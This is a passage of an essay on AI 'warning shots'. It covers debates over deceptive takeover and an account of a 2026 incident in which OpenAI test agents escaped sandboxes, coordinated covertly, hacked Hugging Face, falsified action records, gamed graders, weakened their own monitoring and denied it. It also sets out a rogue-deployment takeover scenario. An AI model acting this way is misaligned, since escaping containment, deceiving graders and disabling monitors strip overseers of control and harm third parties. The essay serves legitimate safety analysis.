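In an online exchange that began in 2020, Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a different reason to doubt that small failures would come first. He expected the most advanced AI systems to be very similar, because training one from scratch costs so much that most would be copies or adaptations of another. If the original had learned to appear well behaved during training while pursuing other aims, and nobody noticed, the others would probably share the fault. They could coordinate easily, wait for a good moment and all turn against people at once, leaving no chance to recover. Hubinger thought this could happen even if AI improved without any sudden jump.

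Shah replied that the story depended on an unstated jump, in which the AI systems taken together go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfectly timed revolt. He saw no reason to expect a group of systems to improve so abruptly if a single system is unlikely to. He also doubted that building the systems similarly would give them similar aims, or that similarity would make them cooperate, since people are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate.

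He listed five ways in which people might get a warning:

- an AI too incompetent to have clear aims does something that shows how a more capable one would deceive people
- an AI with bad aims tries to deceive people and is caught
- an AI that is about to be replaced tries a plan that it knows will probably fail
- a researcher demonstrates convincingly that an AI has bad aims
- another AI demonstrates it

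Shah thought that only the last of these becomes less likely when all the systems are alike. Hubinger thought that two others did as well, because a coordinated revolt is harder to bungle than an attempt by a single system, and because an AI has less to fear from being replaced if its successor will have similar aims. He expected aims to persist because companies would copy or adapt existing models, reuse the same training process, and use one generation of AI to help build the next.

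They also meant different things by "warning". Hubinger counted only cases in which a deployed AI system caused obvious real-world harm. Shah also counted laboratory discoveries that could persuade experts. He thought warnings were almost certain by that standard, and put the chance of one that did major damage at about 60 per cent, assuming no sudden jump and no earlier solution to the problem.

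### Whether a capable system would wait

A third participant in the exchange best explained how a takeover could come without warning even if an AI's abilities improved gradually. To take over, an AI must be able to seize control, deceive people, and judge whether an attempt would succeed. If it became good at deception and at judging its chances before it became strong enough to win, its first attempt would probably succeed. The participant compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain gets no warning even though support grew steadily.

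Shah accepted that people might never see an AI try to take over and fail. He thought this mattered less than it seemed, because AI systems would also have reasons to deceive people about smaller things, just as people constantly lie to each other for ends far short of taking over the world. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The reply was that an AI caught stealing from its owner would lose the money and be shut down, so it would have reason to hold back from small crimes too.

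How often an AI's attempts would fail depends heavily on its prospects if it waits. Let p be the chance that an attempt made now would succeed, and q the chance that the AI, or a successor with the same aims, would succeed later if it waited. An AI that cares only about succeeding eventually does better to wait whenever q is larger than p. An AI due to be replaced by a model with different aims might have a q of only 0.05. It would gain by trying even if p were 0.1, and nine in ten such attempts would fail, probably visibly. If its successors shared its aims, q might be 0.9. It would then wait until p was above 0.9, and fewer than one attempt in ten would fail and alert anybody.

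These numbers are invented, and a real system could misjudge its chances and fail more often than it expected. But they show why it mattered to Hubinger and Shah whether successive models would share the same aims. They also show that a system has reason to wait only if its aim will still matter to it later. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said that developers train AI on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most. He would expect a system that learned to cheat in such training to do whatever raised its score within that time. A system with such a short-term aim would have no use for a plan that takes years, though Shah does not rule out that the habit of cheating could turn into some longer ambition.

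### Strong systems and weak ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, go further than Hubinger. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not blunder in a way that let people shut it down at the last moment, so any disaster that people survive must have come from a much less capable system. They add that such a disaster would probably not lead people to act against superintelligence.

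These are two separate claims, and only one concerns the order of events. The claim that strong systems give no warning is a version of the argument about waiting, and it has the same weak points. It holds for an AI that has lasting aims, judges its position well and does not need to hurry. It does not imply that nothing will go wrong before a decisive failure. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves answer "Maybe" when asked whether there will be warning shots.

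The worry that weak systems give no warning about strong ones is serious, but it assumes that a survivable failure has already happened. It concerns whether people can understand the failure and whether its lesson carries over to later systems. Suppose a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might conclude that the danger was bad people getting hold of the technology, and ask for freedom to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might say that a cleverer AI would have seen through the trick. People would have survived the disaster and drawn the wrong lesson from it.

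Soares and Yudkowsky largely agree with Shah that weak AI will fail before strong AI succeeds, but they disagree about the failures in between. Shah expects failures to become more serious as AI improves, which would make them harder to dismiss. Soares and Yudkowsky observe that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They suspect that AI may never do anything unmistakably alarming while it is still too weak to be a threat.

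### The failures of 2026

That suspicion looks weaker since July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the same acts by a person would have been a serious crime.

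This was one of several failures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the first large wave of activity on the internet to June. They also mention a July incident in which an Anthropic system manipulated people. People could still investigate and correct what had gone wrong after each failure, and all the systems involved were too weak to take control of the world. Survivable failures have therefore come before any decisive one, contrary to the expectation that AI would cause no serious trouble until it was strong enough to take control.

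The July attack also bears on the argument between Hubinger and Shah, because most of the trouble came from a single research model running as many separate agents. Hubinger had expected similar systems to cooperate easily, and these did. Cotra reports that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and that they did not leave the work to others. In less than a week, they put more than 70,000 messages and files on the first message board they used heavily. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, so the attack also weakens the case for blocking communication as a defence against coordinated takeovers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, concludes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI systems may already coordinate better and much faster than people do.

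But the agents, which were trying to get a good score on a test, acted as soon as they saw a way to cheat, rather than waiting as Hubinger's argument would predict. This fits Shah's expectation that AI would learn to chase short-term rewards, though imperfectly, because some of the projects continued after the agents that began them had finished. It also wasn't a clean test of Hubinger's view, which was about AI systems that had faked good behaviour throughout training in order to gain power later. Nobody has shown that the July agents had such a plan.

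Shah's prediction about deception was closer to what happened. He had expected people to catch an AI deceiving them before deception became fatal. The investigators found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the records they examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. They discovered this only on the second-to-last day.

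The tampering came to light because the agents were trying to fool the automatic program that marked their tests and, according to Cotra, made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had tried. Serious, visible failures might continue until AI is strong enough to take control, as Shah's argument suggests. Or they might stop earlier, once AI systems have both a reason to hide from people and the skill to do it. We should have expected something like the July attack in 2026 on either view, so the attack gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. Cotra fears that the attack may be the last clear warning before it is too late.

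Opinions also differ on how far below the danger level these systems were. Cotra judged the attack to be more than halfway to a full takeover, measured against the known cases of cheating from six months before. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, sees nothing close to an AI that would break into other computers and copy itself there to survive. He writes that people can still turn these systems off once they find them, although he adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to miss what their own systems are doing. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to describing the agents as human rebels, arguing that this hides the practical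 problems. That may well be right, but the order of events is the same whether the agents rebelled or merely pursued a test score too hard.

Cotra worries that Ronacher's condition, that people find the systems, may not hold. She thinks AI agents will probably be able, within about six months of the attack, to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. From there she imagines a slow takeover. The agents interfere with the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. Meanwhile, the company hands them more and more of its work, including the development of their successors, and governments and armies come to depend on the results. People would have many opportunities to discover and fix the problem, and early discovery would be one more survivable failure, but the plan doesn't require a visible failure at any stage.

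Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the first step has already happened. The investigators examined only activity from 7 to 13 July. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having established a lasting presence inside the company after 12 July.

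## Whether AI failures are noticed and explained

People can learn from a survivable failure only if someone notices it and works out why it happened. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of whether this happens with AI. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack and let the work continue. After the attack, they took a week to discover that the attackers were their own agents. A detailed explanation came about six weeks after the attack, compared with four years for Flight 800, but OpenAI decided which questions outsiders could ask.

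### From the first note to the public statement

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to stop an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Many of these sandboxes had no direct access to the internet, but agents could fetch software from a shared store inside the company. On 12 May, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to work alone began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May, some agents had also used the store to get onto the internet.

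Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, but the work continued. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the store late on 4 July.

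The crash led to a second investigation. Responders found that the agents had taken control of the store, so they shut it down, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, and they had a new message board by that afternoon. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff detected neither this breakout nor the first.

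From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of the network, and they copied private code and data. Early on 12 July most of the agents stopped at the same moment, and 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

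The law professor Kate Klonick recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out, though it suspected a leading AI company (Klonick (2026), *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*). On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack only because different agents set off an alarm on 19 July. In a separate test, these agents had found keys that the earlier agents left behind and were using them to break into OpenAI's own research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

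### Why the early signs did not stop the work

The team that saw the message board in May did not convey its significance to the people who would later need to know. The responders of 27 June also identified it, eight days before the store crashed in July. The crash was the third sign of it, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were still not aware of the message board or of what it meant that agents were communicating.

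OpenAI gives no reason for the 27 June advice to let the run continue. One likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test. Signs that a program was searching the network for openings would have looked like a break-in if they had come from an accountant's computer, but during the test they could pass for agents doing their task a little too broadly. The responders needed to ask whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or the test itself. NASA's staff had made a similar mistake about damaged seals and loose foam.

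On 5 July staff stopped the work but treated the problem as a software fault. They repaired it, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the tests. The repair fixed that fault, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and still stood to gain from cheating, so they looked for another way out and found one. NASA could redesign the joint that failed on Challenger and expect it to hold, because a joint does not search for new ways to fail. Closing one route out of a sandbox gives much less protection while the agents inside keep trying to leave.

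OpenAI had also built automatic monitors that might have caught the agents earlier. They look for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. But OpenAI did not run the monitors on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

This estimate deserves some caution, since OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents had done. An alert alone would not have been enough either, because staff had received one on 27 June and carried on. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued unless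 somebody saw a reason to stop it. Kroll and colleagues recommend this sort of advance commitment.

Even the successful response on 19 July was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent that could use such credentials to turn off alerts might go unnoticed next time.

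Security specialists were less surprised by the escape than by OpenAI's failure to see it. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that several specialists at the Black Hat security conference in August said that agents had left their test environments before and that AI companies should have had the controls to catch this as it happened. OpenAI has largely conceded the point. It admitted in its technical report that some early signals "could have" brought an earlier response, and wrote in a summary published the same day that they "should have" done so.

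### Failures that outsiders found, or nobody did

Hugging Face detected its attacker because it employs people to look for intruders. Most of the other sites the agents visited had nobody looking. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. They traded more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites and requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The wiki edits ran from May to July, but Fortune (2026) reported this activity only in September, after independent researchers had traced it.

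In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had reported finding nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of other cases in which its models had used login details exposed on the internet. The later discoveries do not contradict the claim about severity, but they show that the activity was more widespread than the public knew.

One case involved a German wiki that agents had taken over for their own messages. Fortune (2026) writes that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report on it from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. US congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

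Two cases involving governments took even longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that it took two months to be detected and reported (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied having done it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled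 their own monitoring*, 2026).

The Philadelphia tip had been marked as spam. It presumably looked like any other worthless message to the police, and only Anthropic had the records to show that an AI had sent it. The Hugging Face attack did enough damage to make the victim investigate. People affected by a small failure have much less reason to investigate, and they may never find out that an AI was involved. This is a problem for the hope that we will learn what we need to know from many minor failures before a major one, because the minor failures have to be visible, and in these cases the developer was often the only party able to see them.

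### Six days at OpenAI

Executives at other AI companies immediately demanded details from OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July by saying that the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had brought in two outside research groups: METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies ways of controlling them. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

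Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. With only two days, they would probably have missed the agents' tampering with their records.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the main message board, which about 1,200 agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing credits that METR valued at roughly $400,000.

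They found that around 95 per cent of the roughly 700 agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, running with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

The inquiry also changed the accepted account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR, they did it mainly to learn how an automatic marker worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to steal the solutions to their ExploitGym tasks. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The investigators found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But the agents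 believed that the marker would also check how they had obtained the answer and fail them for cheating.

The marker OpenAI was using made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions, so the two reports published on 26 August differ somewhat on the agents' main motive. This affects the choice of remedy. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that already have them and want to deceive whoever checks their work.

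### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The terms left out the first message boards in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how OpenAI had conducted its investigation, and what it planned to change.

The investigators had seven questions to answer, all about the models, their instructions or their behaviour. None covered why the staff on call had let the run continue on 27 June, or why the leaders handling the July crash had not heard about the message board. Macrae found causes of the Tempe crash in staffing, supervision and safety management as well as in the car's software. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI is the public's only source on such organisational causes, and the company said in August that it was still reviewing them.

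OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed the investigators thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, and it cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it could not check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR describes these instructions in general terms, saying that they told each agent to use only the specified weakness.

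Some of the difficulty came from the amount of material rather than from OpenAI's terms. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), and three people could not read them all. They had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and these were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive when it proposed a change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR noticed no outright lies but could not be sure that it would have caught one.

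This problem will probably grow. METR believes its team could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and larger groups of agents will leave even longer records. If people need AI to understand an AI failure, their explanation is only as reliable as the models they use. Unlike a flight recorder, those models might be biased in favour of the system under investigation.

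Critics of the terms objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could remove passages and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect, but outsiders still get access to their systems.

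OpenAI said that quotations and training details were its intellectual property. It also told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the exact time of each agent's actions with the time and computing power available. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it to researchers after the incident. The company widened the investigators' access when they asked for more, and METR praises its staff for their openness. But while protecting trade secrets can justify removing a training method from a report, it does not explain why the inquiry could not ask about decisions by staff.

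METR wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators and worried that a harsh report might discourage them. It acknowledged that this had influenced some of its judgements during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB also depends on the goodwill of airlines and manufacturers, but it does not need an invitation to investigate a crash. In late July, according to The Decoder, METR had proposed a more regular arrangement in which companies would log all such incidents and send the most serious for a deeper investigation into why the agents acted as they did.

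### A cause that engineers can repair

OpenAI traced the attack to four patterns in the agents' behaviour and to several failures of its own. The first pattern, *reward hacking*, is earning a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend.

| Cause | OpenAI's evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Complex cheating became more common during training and sometimes earned a reward | Judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded |
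| Agents did not give up on tasks that seemed impossible | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from these | Reward agents for stopping or asking when a task is broken |
| Agents communicated without permission | Serious cases became more common during training | Seal sandboxes off more thoroughly and train on situations with many agents |
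| Agents adopted one another's goals | One agent dropped its objection to unauthorised hacking after another told it to go ahead | Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Monitors did not cover the tests | The monitors recognised the misconduct when OpenAI ran them afterwards | Monitor all training and tests in which models this capable use tools |
| Staff did not act on early warnings | A team saw the message board in May | Set rules for who must respond and who can stop a run |

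Investigators find causes like the last two in other industries, and people know roughly how to deal with them. The first four are harder, as a comparison with the Apollo 1 fire suggests. NASA's investigators never proved exactly where the spark came from, though they thought an electrical fault most likely. They could still explain why the fire killed three men. The cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA installed a quick-opening hatch, replaced much of the flammable material and changed the mixture of gases in the cabin on the launch pad. It could then test these changes by setting fire to a mock-up.

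OpenAI can list the conditions that led to the attack, much as NASA could for the fire, but it cannot trace how those conditions produced the attack. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can yet read these as an engineer reads a wiring diagram. So OpenAI has to infer causes from patterns. It found that cheating rose over a training run and that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. It concludes that the rewards in training "may have contributed" to the agents' later conduct, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. These inferences are reasonable, but they don't identify what inside the model produced the behaviour.

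OpenAI also ran an experiment, which is more convincing. It built a new test of how readily a model breaks into the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, the rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence for the sociotechnical view that safety depends on the setting. It also gives OpenAI a remedy it can use without understanding how the model works internally, just as NASA could remove the fuel for a fire without finding the spark. But nobody knows whether the effect would hold in a situation unlike the test.

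A retrained model is also harder to test than a fireproof cabin, because the model may be trying to pass. Suppose OpenAI rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible, and the model then stops whenever someone tests it. It may have learned to respect the limits of its task, or it may have learned what the people marking it want to see. The second is a real possibility, since the July agents spent days reasoning about how a marker would judge them and looking for ways to mislead it.

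Investigators of AI failures have one advantage over NASA, which lost much of the evidence in the Apollo 1 cabin to the fire. The model behind the July attack still exists, so researchers could in principle put exact copies of it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one condition each time, to find out which conditions mattered. After the model attacked another company, OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to it, but outsiders therefore cannot run the experiments most likely to explain the attack.

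### What kind of warning it was

Cotra calls the attack a "major warning shot" because the agents acted on a far larger scale, and with more cooperation and deception, than in earlier known cases of cheating. OpenAI uses the same phrase and describes the attack as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

Klonick thinks this way of talking serves the company. She wrote on 29 July, a month before the two reports, mainly in response to OpenAI's first statement, which she thought presented a failure of control as proof of how powerful its models were. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and so advertises the product it warns about. In her account, OpenAI turned off its safeguards and built a poor sandbox,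 and the models got out "because someone left the door open". She fears that lawmakers who accept OpenAI's version will write rules for runaway machines and neglect ordinary corporate carelessness.

Others have made similar objections. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In an interview that the AI Now Institute shared, Khlaaf said that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack entirely, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI escape responsibility.

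The August reports support much of the charge of carelessness. Staff had the chance to stop the run on 27 June, the monitors were not watching, and a fifth of the tasks may have had no solution. The reports are harder to reconcile with the idea that the agents only followed instructions. OpenAI had told each agent to attack one target in one way, and nobody had asked them to work together. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, and Redwood Research and METR found that agents did so despite recognising that it was outside their task. A few refused, one because it considered the attack "clearly unethical".

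Klonick's image of an open door also fits only part of the evidence. OpenAI's choice to connect its sandboxes to a shared store was a mistake, but the agents escaped through weaknesses in the software that nobody had known about. Axios reports that agents at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also broken out of containment, which makes it less likely that the problem was limited to one badly run laboratory.

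The essayist Gwern Branwen has observed that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Records can establish that 700 agents attacked a company, but not that the attack is a sign of worse to come, because that depends on what else a person believes about AI. A failure can therefore be fully explained before people recognize it as a warning. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* starts from the related puzzle of why the July hack made such a strong impression when little about it was new. METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies, and they had caused much less alarm.

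Klonick and Cotra could therefore agree on nearly every event between May and July and still disagree about what to do next. More detail about those weeks is unlikely to settle that disagreement. Running the same research model in a properly sealed sandbox, with the monitors on and tasks it can solve, would be a better test. If the agents stopped trying to get out, Klonick's explanation would account for most of what happened. If they kept trying, better sandboxes would still be worth having, but the fault would lie partly in the model. OpenAI has the model, and nobody outside the company can currently run this test.

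## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Suppose OpenAI found a way to train its research model to stop trying to leave its sandbox. It would have learned the method from a model that could not take control of the world, but would want to rely on it for later models that could. Every lesson from an AI incident has this limitation, because people can learn only from failures that leave them able to learn. The fuel-tank rule that followed the loss of Flight 800 came from one Boeing 747 and protected similar aircraft. Rules made after an AI incident may have to protect people from systems far more capable than the one that failed.

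### Before and After

Soares and Yudkowsky use "Before" for the time when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "After" for the time when it is strong enough. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that what people learn Before may fail them After. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers can experiment safely only on AI that would fail if it tried to take control.
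2. An AI that judges its position correctly knows that it would fail, while a stronger one knows that it would succeed. Developers cannot remove this difference, because it is what makes the experiments safe.
3. To apply a finding from the weaker AI to the stronger one, developers need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable and sees real opportunities.
4. They cannot fully test that theory without giving an AI a real opportunity.
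5. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people rely on them in new conditions, and this failure would be decisive.

To illustrate the second step, they imagine you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching and could throw him out, and he could not order the army to intimidate parliament. You would therefore learn little from his good behaviour about how he would rule the country.

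Developers could test a weak AI by trying to fool it into believing that it could take over. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that this tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that has been told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and understands it in detail.

They use the history of physics to argue that even a large amount of evidence might be too little. Newton's mechanics gave very accurate predictions but fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. The only early signs of this were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. If humanity's survival had depended on a delivery to a distant star, a regulator would have been right to forbid the launch because of the Mercury error, even though the decision would have seemed absurd.

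Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI [artificial superintelligence]*, takes further examples from space probes, which engineers cannot retrieve for repair. NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Its engineers had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in conditions resembling space, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Eleven months later, three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit, they lost contact with it. The most likely explanation is that vapour from the fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded. Ground tests had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

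A faulty software update to the Viking 1 lander left NASA unable to correct the fault. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent the update by radio to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Developers hope to retrain or shut down an AI that misbehaves, but they can do so only if the failure leaves those controls working.

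These examples show that careful engineers can fail in new conditions, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky chose missions that ended badly, and even Viking 1 landed successfully on its first attempt. A thorough check on Earth could probably have caught the faulty update. His comparison with AI is more persuasive than the failures themselves. NASA lost some of its spacecraft even though it understood them far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model.

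### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he thinks people can still learn something about alignment from experiments and failures before it. For example, researchers can study small models that reproduce alignment failures. They can also study in advance how an AI might behave well only to deceive its trainers, a problem that could otherwise hide all the others.

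Christiano expects more difficulty with institutions. Engineers usually solve technical problems because their products fail until they do. A company can probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so it may not have to face the problem until it is too late. He says this makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" but has much less effect on the scientific one. If he is right, people who work on institutions are working on the right problem, but they cannot count on the pressure that usually makes institutions improve. NASA could not ignore the loss of the Mars Observer, but a company may be able to ignore a model's cheating on tests if the model still sells well.

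Yudkowsky replies that he never said people could learn nothing. He says the Mars Observer came close to succeeding because of NASA's experience with earlier probes, and that the question is whether people will have learned enough. Commenting on his post, the alignment researcher Sam Marks agrees that the dispute is about how much people can learn, so he does not find the historical examples decisive. Marks expects work with weaker AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has measured that resemblance.

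In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith uses the Moon landing, which engineers got right after rehearsing in safer conditions, to separate two claims that people often treat as one. One is that the first critical try has to succeed. The other is that people cannot learn enough from safer settings to make success likely. Someone who accepts the first claim still needs a separate argument for the second.

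The rocket comparison cannot support that argument, because rockets do not detect rehearsals and behave differently in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a switch labelled "test". The switch is on in every rehearsal and off whenever astronauts are aboard, it affects many other parts of the program, and nobody can read the code. Rehearsals would then reveal much less about how the capsule behaves with astronauts aboard. An AI clever enough to recognise a test poses the same problem. The agents in the July attack had already spent days working out how an automatic grader would judge them.

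Even so, Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. Researchers can also test an AI in ways they could never test a friend, by running it through an enormous number of situations, changing one detail at a time, and repeating the tests after each change to its training.

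Kokotajlo treats being a first try as a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit was almost entirely a first try, while sending a new crew up in a capsule design that has already flown ten times is hardly one. Developers could make a critical try less of a first by running realistic tests that the AI does not recognise as tests, and less critical by using several layers of monitoring. He complains that AI companies instead tend to combine many changes in each new model after only basic tests of each change.

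Kokotajlo guesses that people would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through a single first critical try if nothing else made it harder. But he expects several such tries, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. At those odds, the chance of surviving two independent tries is about 44 per cent. Taking into account the secrecy and haste of the AI race, he puts the chance of failure under the companies' present plans at 80 or 90 per cent.

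The tries would probably not be independent, however. Carlsmith says getting through the first would be evidence that the method works, and would also give people a powerful AI they could trust to help with the next. But a generation with a hidden fault could pass that fault on to its successor.

### If each step is small

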